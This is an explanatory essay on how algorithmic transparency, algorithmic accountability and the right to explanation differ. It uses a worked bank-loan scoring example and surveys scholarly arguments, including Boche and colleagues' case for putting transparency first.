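# Algorithmic transparency, algorithmic accountability and the right to explanation: how they differ and which one matters for engineering

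## What are the three principles, and what problem do they answer?

Algorithmic transparency, algorithmic accountability and the right to explanation are three principles for software that makes decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, shortlist a job applicant or pay a benefit. Algorithmic transparency means that those who use, regulate or are affected by an algorithm should be able to see the factors that determine its decisions. Algorithmic accountability means that an identifiable party must answer for the algorithm's results and bear the consequences. The right to explanation entitles a person to learn the reasons for an algorithm-based decision about them.

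All three principles address the same problem. An organisation can use an algorithm to make decisions about very large numbers of people, while those people, and sometimes the organisation's own staff, have no idea how the algorithm works.

### How software decides about a person

An algorithm is a series of steps for solving a problem or reaching a defined result. An algorithm used to make decisions about people starts with inputs, which are facts about a person expressed as numbers or categories, such as income or the number of late payments. It combines the inputs according to a rule to produce an output, usually a score or a category, which an organisation then acts on.

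A programmer can write the rule directly, or a computer can derive it from past cases through machine learning, which produces a trained model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, until the outputs match the known outcomes of the past cases as closely as possible.

Credit scoring is one of the oldest examples. The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual procedure. The model builder collects records of past borrowers, including (by a traditional rule of thumb) at least 1,500 who defaulted, and looks for characteristics that predict default, typically settling on eight to fifteen. A statistical analysis then assigns points to each value of each characteristic. A new applicant's score is the sum of the points, and each lender decides what score is good enough. A loan officer working by hand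 may reject an application as soon as it fails one criterion, whereas in a scoring system strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

Consider a bank that uses a much smaller formula of this kind:

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) − 3 × number of missed payments

The bank approves any applicant who scores 5 or more. Ana earns €35,000 a year and has one missed payment on file. Her income, counted in tens of thousands of euros, gives her 2 × 3.5 = 7 points, and the missed payment subtracts 3, so she scores 4 and the bank refuses the loan. The 2 and the 3 are the weights, and the 5 is the threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but Ana can't check it because she has only a letter of refusal and doesn't know the weights or the threshold.

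Ana is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system to make decisions. The developer built the system, and a regulator is a public authority that sets or enforces the rules for both developer and deployer. A bank can develop its own model, but the developer and deployer are often different firms. In the United States, Fair Isaac develops the FICO credit score, three national credit-reporting agencies calculate it from their files, and lenders use it. The Federal Reserve cited Fair Isaac's estimate that FICO scores played a part in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year.

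Credit-reporting agencies collect records from tens of thousands of sources and must match each item to a person, sometimes when the identification number is wrong or missing, or after the person has changed name or address. The missed payment on Ana's file might therefore be somebody else's, in which case the formula would work as its developer intended and still give her the wrong score.

In some organisations a member of staff makes the final decision, but the software still influences it when it draws that person's attention to some of the information or recommends an outcome (Diakopoulos, 2013, *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*).

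### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque to an observer who cannot see or understand its workings. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the complexity of machine learning. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) adopts these as barriers to transparency.

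Companies keep their algorithms secret to protect a trade secret or their reputation, and because they worry that people who know the criteria will game them. Public bodies can be just as secretive. Diakopoulos noted that US freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets, so a federal agency can refuse a request about software it bought from a supplier.

He also described a case of partial disclosure. From 2007 New York City's education department used a statistical model to rank about 15 percent of its teachers by their contribution to pupils' learning. News organisations eventually obtained the rankings through a freedom-of-information request. Analysis of the data showed that the same teacher's scores across different pupils or classes had a correlation of only 24 percent, which suggests that the scores were very noisy. But the criteria behind the rankings remained unavailable, so outsiders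 could see that something was wrong but could not find out why.

Lack of skill is a barrier even when nothing is secret. Most people cannot read program code, so publishing it does little for them. Ana could follow her bank's formula if someone wrote it out for her, but probably not if she had to find it in several thousand lines of banking software.

Burrell's remaining source, complexity, affects experts as well. She described a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. Ana's formula has two weights, each with an obvious meaning. A large neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units, can have billions of weights, and a single one rarely means anything on its own. Even a developer who can see every weight may be unable to tell from them why one applicant failed.

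A remedy for one source of opacity may do nothing about another. A court order can end secrecy, and a plain-language description can make up for missing skill, but neither makes a complicated model simple. Opacity also depends on the observer. A model that is secret from Ana may be open to the bank's managers, who lack the training to read it.

### What each principle asks for

*Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) briefly defines the three principles side by side. Boche is an information theorist, and Fono and Kutyniok are mathematicians.

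Under their definition of algorithmic transparency, the factors that determine the result should be visible to the legislator, the operator, the user and other affected individuals. Ana's bank would have to open its formula, including the weights and threshold, to inspection. The requirement covers the whole system, whether or not the bank has refused anybody. Some writers extend it to disclosing that software is involved at all. The engineering textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* cites a 2015 study of Facebook users, 62 percent of whom did not know that the company selected the posts in their feeds automatically.

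Boche and colleagues describe algorithmic accountability as the question of which party, individual "or possibly system" should answer for harm or losses from algorithm-based decisions, particularly faulty ones. If the missed payment on Ana's file is not hers, someone has to correct the record, reconsider the loan and perhaps compensate her. That could be the bank, the developer or the credit-reporting agency. Including systems is hard to reconcile with the idea that the accountable party bears the consequences, since a program can't pay damages or lose a licence.

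Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, trace the general idea of accountability to John Locke and Adam Smith, who held that officials must justify their actions to those they act for. Kacianka and Pretschner also warn software developers that the word has many definitions. Some include punishment for bad conduct, while others allow it only for refusing to give an account.

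The right to explanation belongs to one person and concerns one decision. In Boche and colleagues' version, the individual is entitled to know all the relevant factors "and their specific expression", meaning their values in that person's case. Ana would learn that income and missed payments counted, and that the bank had recorded an income of €35,000 and one missed payment. A less demanding version would give her only the main reason for the refusal.

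Algorithmic transparency has no universally accepted definition, according to *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site. The article distinguishes explainability, meaning whether a human can understand how an outcome came about, from access to information about the algorithm.

### Where the phrases come from

The concerns behind these principles are several decades older than the terms. According to the Federal Reserve, large retail stores and finance companies began using credit scores in the late 1950s, and most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers were using them by the end of the 1970s.

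In March 1976 the US Congress passed the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, which contain an early form of each principle. A creditor had to notify applicants of its decision within thirty days, and anyone it turned down was entitled to a statement of the "specific reasons". A Federal Reserve circular (1976) on the new rules used the word "explanation" for this statement. A creditor that broke the law was liable for the applicant's actual damages, and a private creditor also for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. Congress also left courts free to order a creditor to disclose its credit-granting standards in a lawsuit. But it did not require creditors to publish those standards, so an applicant could get reasons and a legal remedy without seeing them.

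The phrase "algorithmic accountability" came into wide use through journalism. Nicholas Diakopoulos wrote a report on it for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University in December 2013. The phrase had already appeared that October in mathbabe's *Rage Against the Algorithms* (2013), a guest post about the same line of work. Diakopoulos wanted reporters to investigate the power that organisations exercise through software, and he doubted that voluntary disclosure would help them much. He proposed that they reverse engineer the software instead, by varying the inputs, recording the outputs and inferring the rule.

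The *Wall Street Journal* had done this in 2013 with online shops, simulating visits from different places and with different browsing histories. It found that distance from a rival's store explained about 90 percent of the pattern in the prices at Staples, an office-supplies chain. Outsiders who use this method can correctly find that a system treats people differently but still be wrong about the reason. When ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, analysed emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, it reported in one instance that the campaign was targeting people by age. The campaign had actually used donation history, which is correlated with age.

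Diakopoulos also did much to popularise the term "algorithmic transparency". The Tow Center for Digital Journalism published his proposal for a transparency standard in the media in April 2015. The usual reference is his 2016 paper with Michael Koliska on algorithms in the news media. They held focus groups with 50 people from journalism and universities to discuss what a news organisation could disclose about its algorithms. The participants identified many things it could disclose about the data, the model, the inferences and the interface. They also saw two obstacles, which were that organisations have little incentive to disclose and that the detail may overwhelm readers.

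The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the main international society of computing professionals. In January 2017 its US policy council, USACM, brought the phrases "algorithmic transparency" and "algorithmic accountability" together in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*. The council and its European counterpart issued a joint version that May. None of the statement's seven principles is called "transparency", but the principles on explanation, the provenance of training data, and keeping records for audits cover it.

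USACM lists accountability and explanation separately and words accountability more strongly. Institutions "should be held responsible" for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even where a detailed explanation is not feasible, but they "are encouraged" to produce explanations. Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the council, conceded in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased results.

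The phrase "right to explanation" became common through a dispute among academics in Oxford. In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Goodman and Flaxman wrote that it would "effectively create" such a right, and other researchers, public bodies and the press made similar claims. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had written a reply by the end of that year, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), which argues that the GDPR creates no such right.

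So journalists, lawyers and professional bodies shaped most of this vocabulary, but engineers do much of the work of putting it into practice. Boche and colleagues call transparency the "backbone" of the other two principles, which would make the developer's contribution the decisive one. But in Ana's case the developer only wrote the formula, while the bank chose to use it and sent the letter. Another firm supplied the record of the missed payment, and a court or regulator would decide who, if anyone, owes her something. Which of the three principles can the people who build the system supply?

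## How do the three principles differ, and can one hold without the others?

Transparency is about a system, accountability is about the conduct of a person or organisation, and the right to explanation is about a single decision. Most of the other differences between them follow from this. It also means that one can hold without the others, so a developer who supplies one has not necessarily supplied the rest.

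| | Algorithmic transparency | Algorithmic accountability | Right to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it about? | A system: its factors, weights and thresholds | A party's conduct in building, using or correcting a system | One decision about one person |
| Who owes it? | Whoever holds the information, usually the developer or deployer | An identifiable person or organisation, such as the deployer, the developer or a supplier of data | Usually the deployer, which made the decision |
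| Who receives it? | Users, regulators, affected people, sometimes everyone | A body that can judge the conduct, and anyone with a claim to compensation | The decision subject |
| When does it apply? | For as long as the system is in use, whether or not it has harmed anyone | Mostly after the event | After the decision |
| What would satisfy it? | The observer can find out what determines the system's results | The party has answered for its conduct and faces any consequences | The person knows which factors counted and what values they had |

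The accountability column draws on a definition from public administration research. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish anyone, but Bovens still counts them as forums because they can be very effective in getting people redress. If there is no prospect of consequences, the actor is only providing information. According to a literature survey by Maranke Wieringa that Kacianka and Pretschner cite, writers on algorithmic accountability typically follow Bovens, with an algorithmic system as the subject of the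 explanation.

Accountability comes mainly after the fact, though *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that a forum can also monitor conduct as it happens. An actor that expects to be questioned may also behave better beforehand.

Transparency is less specific about what is disclosed and to whom. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) lists seven things that could be disclosed: data, algorithms, goals, outcomes, compliance with rules, influence by interested parties, and the use of personal data. They could be disclosed to the whole public or only to a few auditors who keep their findings private. Calling a bank "transparent" therefore means little unless we know what is visible and to whom.

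*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as job candidate, recruiter or auditor. A system is transparent to people in a role to the degree that its structure contains the answers to their legitimate questions. Ana wants to know why the bank refused her loan, while a regulator might want to know whether the bank treats applicants with the same record alike. A system could be transparent to one of them and opaque to the other.

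Ana's loan is a simple case for testing whether each principle can hold without the others. She had an income of €35,000 and one missed payment on file, so she scored 2 × 3.5 − 3 = 4, one point below the 5 she needed.

### (a) The formula is public, but nobody answers for errors

Suppose the 3 is a typo and the developer meant 1. Ana should have scored 7 − 1 = 6 and received the loan. A statistician who reads the published formula might well suspect that it penalises missed payments too heavily. But the system is transparent without being accountable, because nobody has to reply to the statistician, correct the number or reopen Ana's application.

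This can happen because, as Bovens explains, openness gives a forum information it needs but does not create a forum or oblige anyone to appear before one. Publicity can still embarrass the bank into acting, but Fox (2007) observes in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* that exposure may not work on the shameless.

Publishing the formula doesn't give Ana a full explanation either. She can work out that someone with her income and no missed payments would score 7, so the bank must have recorded something she didn't expect. It may have been a missed payment or an income below €25,000, since each alone would produce a score under 5. To find out which, she needs the values the bank used as well as the formula.

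### (b) The bank must pay for wrongful refusals, but the formula is secret

One way to arrange this is strict liability, under which a claimant does not have to prove that the other side was careless. The European Parliamentary Research Service discusses a proposal to apply it to algorithmic systems, perhaps with liability depending on how transparent and critical the system is. Ana could win under such a rule without seeing the weights. She might show, for instance, that the bank had promised in its lending policy to accept people with her income and record. A court could then find the refusal wrong and order the bank to pay.

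But a court can't judge a refusal it knows nothing about. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that accountability is impossible without some form of transparency. It quotes the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who wants to see a system's inputs and outputs instead of its design. In Ana's case, the court would see what the bank recorded about her and what it decided.

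If the court also wants the formula, it can see it without making it public, as the US credit law of 1976 allowed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) offers a technical version of this idea. It uses remote attestation, a cryptographic way of proving which software ran on a machine, to give auditors a trail to follow while the model stays secret. The paper adds that this does not prove that the model is free of discrimination or that its overseers are competent.

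So accountability doesn't require public transparency, but someone in a position to judge still needs information. How much they need depends partly on the definition of accountability. If the bank quietly compensated Ana and everyone else who complained, it would pay for its errors, but it would not be accountable in Bovens's sense because it would never have explained or justified what it did.

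Secrecy causes more difficulty when several parties might be at fault. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the example of a hiring algorithm that appears to discriminate. The cause could be a bug, a programmer's typing error, the training data or chance. The developer may have sold the code to a customer who modified it, and a separate firm may have sold the data. Strict liability for the bank would spare Ana from working out who was at fault, but the bank would still have to do so to recover its money from a supplier.

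### (c) Ana gets a reason, but the system stays hidden

The bank now tells Ana only that the missed payment decided her case. It could establish this by resubmitting her application with one item changed at a time. The European Parliamentary Research Service suggests this test for loan applicants who suspect discrimination, because nobody has to open the system. Without the missed payment, Ana scores 7 and passes, so the bank's statement is true.

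Ana would also have passed with an income of €40,000 and the missed payment still on her file, since 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. The bank chose which of these two true reasons to give her. She has no way of knowing it had a choice, and she may spend a year disputing the missed payment or trying to make up for it when a pay rise would have been enough.

Boche and colleagues would entitle Ana to all the relevant factors and their values, which is much better, but much of the system would still be hidden. If the formula also took 4 points from every applicant under 25, the rule would not affect Ana's score, because she is 40, and the bank could reasonably leave it out of her letter. A regulator looking for age discrimination would then learn nothing from her explanation, even if it covered everything that affected her score.

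Boche and colleagues describe the right to explanation as a direct application of transparency. Transparency does make an explanation possible, because anyone who has both the formula and Ana's data can calculate why she failed. But a bank employee can do that calculation, so Ana can receive a correct explanation without seeing the system.

Someone does need access to the real system, though. Brännström and colleagues point out that a truthful explanation is possible only if the system's structure contains an answer to the question. Otherwise, they write, methods that generate explanations afterwards will produce approximations at best and misleading accounts at worst.

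### (d) The explanation is accurate, but the decision is wrong

In this version, the formula is public and Ana's letter is complete. It gives her recorded income as €35,000, lists one missed payment, and shows how the bank arrived at a score of 4. The letter describes the bank's rule and calculation correctly, but the missed payment belongs to another person. With the right record, Ana scores 7 and should have received the loan.

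*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives the reasons it is a good decision. We can justify a self-driving car's stop for a pedestrian as lawful and safe without describing the mechanism that produced it. Ana's bank, by contrast, can describe the mechanism perfectly but has no justification for the result.

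A decision can be unlawful even when all the data behind it is accurate. *Transparency for whom?*, by van Nuenen, Ferrer and colleagues, follows an imaginary customer, Denise, whose bank refuses her life insurance. The engineers look for bias in the data, the model and the way the bank uses the model. Denise's lawyer, who wants to know whether the refusal was justified, discovers that the system took account of Denise's membership of a Facebook group about genetic testing for cancer risk. The bank may therefore have discriminated on genetic information through a proxy, a harmless-looking fact that stands in for another.

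Ana's explanation is useful because she knows that she has never missed a payment, so the letter tells her what to dispute. Whether she can prove the error depends on how much detail she gets. Brännström and colleagues quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that the information people need depends on the right they are trying to use. They need to see which factors counted to use a right against discrimination, and to see errors to use a right of correction. "One missed payment" gives Ana little to check. The date, the lender's name and the personal details used to match the record to her would help more. But the credit-reporting agency, not the bank, probably holds those, and the developer of the formula may never have had them.

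Even after Ana finds the error, someone must have a duty to correct it and reconsider the loan, and further explanation doesn't create that duty.

### How scholars arrange the concepts

Most writers connect the three ideas in a hierarchy or a sequence. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) relies mainly on dictionary definitions. It defines explainability as the ability to make an algorithm understandable to a human, which may concern the whole algorithm (global) or one decision (local). Transparency means that information about the algorithm is available for scrutiny, whether or not people can understand it.

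One account treats explainability as part of transparency. Transparency contributes to traceability, which here means the ability to locate the factors behind a decision. Traceability helps auditors, who have to find information before they can evaluate it. Accountability is the goal that all of these serve.

Explainability fits somewhat awkwardly inside transparency. Beaudouin and colleagues themselves say that an organisation can release raw information "as-is", and somebody may then have to do more work to make it intelligible. Ana's one-line reason from a hidden system is also hard to place, unless a single reason counts as a small amount of transparency. Beaudouin and colleagues note that Waltl and Vogl (2018) make transparency a part of explainability, while the European Commission (2019) puts explainability, traceability and communication under transparency. They think these disagreements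 matter only as a sign that nobody has settled what the words mean.

More recent papers order the principles similarly. In *Human-controllable AI* (2025), explainability builds on transparency, and accountability is the ultimate aim of both. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), disclosing detailed information about automated decisions makes an organisation more accountable by helping it answer questions from regulators and affected people.

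All of these place accountability last, as a purpose, but something can serve a purpose without being necessary or sufficient for it. The public formula in (a) is plainly not sufficient for accountability. Boche and colleagues go further, saying that accountability is "not possible" without the understanding that transparency provides. If this means that the decision subject or the public must be able to see the system, the secret formula in (b) is a counterexample. The claim is much more plausible if it means that somebody must be able to find out what the system did, especially when a court has to divide the blame among several firms. Even then, transparency is at most a precondition for accountability and does not bring it about by itself.

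Other authors define these terms differently. A policy paper by Alvarez and colleagues, reprinted in Ferrara's doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), uses "AI accountability" for the need to gauge the reasons for a decision, its components and their weights. It uses "AI transparency" for the right of an adversely affected person to understand why the decision was made. The paper's definition of accountability does not require anyone to be answerable. Under Boche and colleagues' definitions, the weights would fall under transparency and the person's "why" under the right to explanation.

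Taken literally, this definition would make Ana's bank accountable as soon as somebody could examine the 2, the 3 and the 5, even if the bank never corrected a mistake. Alvarez and colleagues probably don't intend this, since elsewhere in the paper they describe audits as evaluations for holding people to account. But a company's lawyer could quote the definition on its own.

### Why people swap the terms, and what goes wrong

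Part of the confusion comes from the word "accountability". Bovens traces it to bookkeeping, and to William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. It has since become a general term of praise that can cover transparency, fairness, efficiency and integrity. Bovens calls it "a dustbin filled with good intentions". French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent, so the distinction between accountability and responsibility is easy to lose in translation.

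The practices also look alike at first, because accountability starts with someone giving information and reasons, which an onlooker could easily mistake for disclosure or explanation. The difference appears later, when a forum asks a hostile question or orders a remedy.

The technical vocabulary is also confusing. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability" while others use them interchangeably. Beaudouin and colleagues treat them as synonyms, but Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish them. They consider a simple linear formula interpretable because a reasonably skilled person can see how the inputs lead to the output. It becomes explainable only when some method communicates the relevant weights in a form that a layperson can follow. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, mistakenly presented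 two other researchers' definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability, then corrected this in a footnote added after publication.

A mix-up like that does little harm in a textbook, but it matters more when an organisation uses one principle to answer a demand for another. Suppose that Ana, with somebody else's missed payment on her file, asks the bank to put things right, and the bank replies that its code is on its website. That reply concerns how the bank's system works and doesn't address her complaint about what the bank did. It may not even shed much light on the system, since a European Parliamentary Research Service study found that releasing source code would often not provide meaningful transparency. The same study places redress beyond the technical challenges of the algorithm. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) call it a "transparency fallacy"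 when information gives people the illusion of a remedy without substantively helping them.

This can happen even when the organisation isn't confused. Alvarez and colleagues observe that the interests of the deployer and the affected person usually conflict, because the deployer wants to meet its obligations without harming its business, while the person wants enough information to exercise their rights. Publishing some code may cost a bank much less than reopening thousands of refused loans.

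Accountability doesn't replace explanation either. If the bank compensates Ana but doesn't give its reasons, she doesn't know whether to expect another refusal next year. Explanations also don't replace transparency, since a regulator who asks for the formula and receives ten thousand individual explanations still has to work out the formula from them.

Engineers can make a related mistake in good faith. Gyevnar and colleagues compared research on explainable AI with the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. They found that researchers tended to treat transparency as a technical property worth having for its own sake, whereas in the Act it is a means to ends such as accountability and human rights. They warn against reading the Act's transparency requirements as engineering instructions that good design alone can satisfy.

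An engineer therefore needs to know what the recipient will use the information for. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, and any further detail would be a distraction. An investigator who later tries to find out why the car failed needs a detailed record of its decision-making, which will exist only if an engineer designed the car to keep one.

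## Why would an engineer put transparency first?

The most explicit case for starting with transparency is three sentences long. In it, Boche and colleagues explain why their long mathematical article about deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, concentrates on one of three principles. The sentences appeared in the 2024 preprint and, almost unchanged, in the 2025 journal version.

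### The argument in five steps

The first three steps below come from those sentences, and the last two from the mathematics that follows them.

1. The right to explanation is a "direct application" of transparency. If the factors behind a decision are visible, the person affected can learn which of them counted and what values they had.
2. Accountability is "impossible" without a clear understanding of how the algorithm reaches its decisions, and transparency provides that understanding.
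3. Transparency is therefore the "backbone" of the three principles.
4. A decision is transparent only if nothing outside the intended calculation influences it. A computer can add such an influence when it runs the calculation, so transparency needs an implementation that leaves the relation between inputs and outputs unaltered.
5. This requirement is precise enough for a mathematician to prove whether a given type of computer can meet it for a given problem.

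Ana's loan shows what step 4 is meant to prevent. Suppose a programmer stores income as a whole number of tens of thousands, so the program rounds her 3.5 up to 4. She scores 2 × 4 − 3 = 5 and gets the loan, although under the bank's published formula she would score 4 and be refused. Anyone who explained the decision from the formula would get it wrong, because the formula doesn't include the rounding.

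Boche and colleagues changed "not possible" in step 2 of the preprint to "impossible" in the journal version, which doesn't affect the argument. They made a larger change to the discussion of their worked example, a class of problems that includes reconstructing an image from a medical scanner's measurements. In the preprint, this example "enables" them to draw more general conclusions, but in the journal it only "potentially enables" them to, and they add that the results may not carry over to other settings. They became more cautious about how widely the mathematics applies but kept the same argument for putting transparency first.

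Boche and colleagues propose to look for formal technical requirements describing algorithmic transparency, algorithmic accountability and the right to explanation, and they choose to begin with transparency. They don't claim it is the only one of the three that engineers can deliver. They also complain that existing deep learning techniques don't produce models that satisfy all three principles while performing well, which would make little sense if accountability and explanation had nothing to do with engineering. Their argument extends naturally to the stronger claim that engineers should deliver transparency and leave the rest to lawyers, but that claim needs its own defence.

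### Why the argument appeals to engineers

A developer can specify that the program must return 2 × income − 3 × missed payments for every applicant, and a tester can run a thousand invented applications through it and compare the results with the formula. The developer can't write code that obliges the bank to compensate Ana, because legislators and courts decide who is liable for harm. Legislators also grant Ana's rights, which depend on where she lives, whereas the specification is the same in every country.

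The argument also reflects Boche's field. Engineers expect 6G, the generation of mobile networks after 5G, to connect robots and vehicles as well as phones, so a fault could injure someone. In 2022 Boche and Gerhard Fettweis, a communications engineer in Dresden, set out the qualities that would make such a network trustworthy. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that their list included accountability but left out transparency, which an international standard on trustworthiness mentions.

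The 2022 list also included integrity. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok take this concept from the 6G work and apply it to a system that stays within its specified margin of operation. Step 4 applies the same idea to a calculation by requiring that the machine not interfere with the result. Engineers are used to requirements like this, such as the tolerance on a machine part.

Few other aspects of trustworthiness are so well defined. Fettweis and colleagues report that most have no generally accepted measure, and name privacy and benevolence as particularly hard cases. An engineer would understandably prefer a condition that someone can prove.

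*Computing Model and Computing Hardware Selection for ICT* starts from four assumptions about physical problems and algorithmic implementations, and offers a method for hardware and software engineering that "ensures" algorithmic transparency. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok more modestly call a transparent implementation a "minimum requirement" for transparency, and accept that a deep learning model may meet it and still be a black box.

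### Which steps hold?

The word "backbone" could suggest that one thing is necessary for another (the second can't happen without it), sufficient (it is enough by itself), or merely helpful (it makes the second easier or more likely).

The main claim in Step 1 is that transparency is enough to make an explanation possible, as Ana's case showed. Somebody still has to put the result into words she can follow. Public transparency isn't necessary, since the bank can explain a refusal while keeping its formula secret.

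**Step 2** says only that transparency is necessary for accountability, so a transparent system for which nobody is accountable doesn't refute it. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) offers a better objection. If an organisation applies machine learning to data without considering what the results should capture, and the system turns out badly, Kroll would call that malpractice by whoever controls the system. He compares this with medicine, where doctors can't foresee every outcome but are still punished if their care falls below a professional standard. On this view, a regulator could hold Ana's bank to account and penalise it precisely because it relied on a model that nobody understands, whereas step 2 treats that lack of understanding as an obstacle to accountability.

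Boche and colleagues could reasonably reply that somebody must still establish that the model caused the harm, but this requires much less than clearly understanding how the model decides. They also discuss self-driving cars, which might spread without meeting their condition if the cars reduced accidents. They warn that the lack of trustworthiness "may cause liability issues" after a crash. This seems to me the more defensible version of step 2, that opacity makes liability harder but not impossible to settle.

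**Step 3** follows if "backbone" means a shared precondition. But accountability and explanation share many preconditions. For example, the bank must know which application was Ana's before it can explain why it refused her or compensate her, but we wouldn't call the application number the backbone of accountability. We need a further reason to put transparency first, such as that it is the hardest precondition to meet or the one most often missing. Boche and colleagues suggest such a reason when they say that deep learning has lacked trustworthiness throughout its history because its basic approach has not changed.

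**Step 4**, another claim about necessity, is open to doubt. Suppose the bank's website says that the program rounds income to the nearest €10,000. The program still departs from the original formula, but everyone can now see what determines the score. We could say that the bank has adopted a new formula, which its program implements faithfully. The objection therefore works only if someone can state what the machine actually does. Boche and colleagues are mainly interested in harder cases, in which a digital computer can't guarantee the accuracy of its answer for every input.

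Step 5 concerns whether a transparent implementation can exist, not whether the program the bank bought last year is one. According to the journal article, testing can only look for faults, and no automatic procedure can verify every program. *Trustworthiness Verification and Integrity Testing for Wireless Communication Systems* (Boche, Schaefer and colleagues, 2022) similarly shows, for 6G, that digital computers cannot in general verify trustworthiness and integrity. Some programs can still be checked, and a tester could check Ana's formula in an afternoon, but "an implementation can be specified and checked" is a much safer statement about small programs than about large ones.

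Steps 2 and 4 together form a chain of necessary conditions. On the authors' premises, without a transparent implementation there is no transparency, and therefore no accountability, but having such an implementation doesn't show that anyone will be accountable. A regulator can therefore use the argument to conclude that a system will fall short, but not to justify approving one.

### The case for putting accountability first

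Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), a group of lawyers, computer scientists and engineers, order the concepts differently in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*. They compared how governments, professional bodies and researchers use these terms. They sort the concepts by when each one arises, and by whether a system's operator volunteers information ("push") or somebody has to demand it ("pull").

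Transparency comes first in time, as a "basic starting point". The disclosed information must then be intelligible, and the operator can select from it to explain a decision to a particular audience. Reviewability comes next. It lets outsiders demand what they need, so the operator no longer controls the account of what happened. Accountability is the last step.

So Williams and colleagues agree with Boche and colleagues about where the sequence begins, but disagree about what drives it. In their view, the core of accountability is answerability, the obligation to give an account of one's actions and face the consequences, and answerability gives the other concepts their force. They find it hard to see how a principle of transparency could have any practical effect unless someone can call an organisation to account for failing to be transparent.

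Their second reason, which I find more persuasive, is that the form of accountability determines what kind of transparency people need. If a system harms someone and the company investigates, its managers need to know what the system was supposed to do, what happened, who was involved and who was affected. If the case goes to a criminal court, a lay jury may have to understand the evidence, and legal rules govern what each side must disclose and prove.

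Williams and colleagues show that the word "transparency" gives little guidance on its own. In the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, it includes access to source code. For the Royal Society it concerns openness and the reproducibility of research, and for the US Department of Defense it is a way to reduce misperception and accidents. An engineer told to put transparency first could publish some code and be transparent in only one of these senses. Boche and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing one meaning and defining it exactly, but it may not be the meaning that Ana or her lawyer needs.

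In a 1994 case involving the Institute of Dental Surgery, the English judge Sedley said that reasons may, among other things, "alert the recipient to a justiciable flaw in the process", meaning a mistake that a court can deal with. Williams and colleagues quote him to show that explanations are useful in practice mainly because they help people challenge decisions.

Yet Williams and colleagues accept that transparency and explanation have some value in themselves, because consulting people about what happens to them is part of treating them as people. Organisations also sometimes disclose information without any threat of sanctions, and many programmers publish their source code although nobody could penalise them for keeping it private. So neither answerability nor full transparency is strictly necessary for the other.

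Williams and colleagues also give Boche and colleagues some support when they discuss obstacles to accountability. One obstacle is the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contributed to a system that each can blame another. Williams and colleagues think greater transparency and explanation can reduce this problem "at least to some extent". Another obstacle is the habit of treating software faults as inevitable, which they describe as a failure of accountability that needs a direct remedy. A more transparent program seems unlikely to cure that habit.

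### Kroll's case for understanding the whole design

Kroll, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the common criticism that some algorithms are black boxes nobody can understand a category error, because it blames the technology for a choice made by the people in charge of it. Those people decided that the system was good enough for some purpose, so they must have had reasons, and others can examine those reasons even if the calculations are hard to follow.

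He describes two ways to understand a system. One is to study what its designers wanted it to do, how they built it, which alternatives they rejected, and why. Aircraft engineers, for example, begin with properties that must always hold, such as that when a pilot moves a control, the corresponding surface on the plane moves too. This may lead them to fit several actuators, the devices that move the surface, in case one fails. The other way is to test the system and measure its inputs, outputs and effects.

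Kroll illustrates the value of testing with the example of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail decisions. ProPublica found that the system wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. This was partly because the designers required a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. When arrest rates differ between groups, that requirement makes unequal error rates mathematically unavoidable. Measuring the outcomes revealed the disparity and knowing the design goal helped explain it, whereas a list of the factors in one defendant's score would have done neither.

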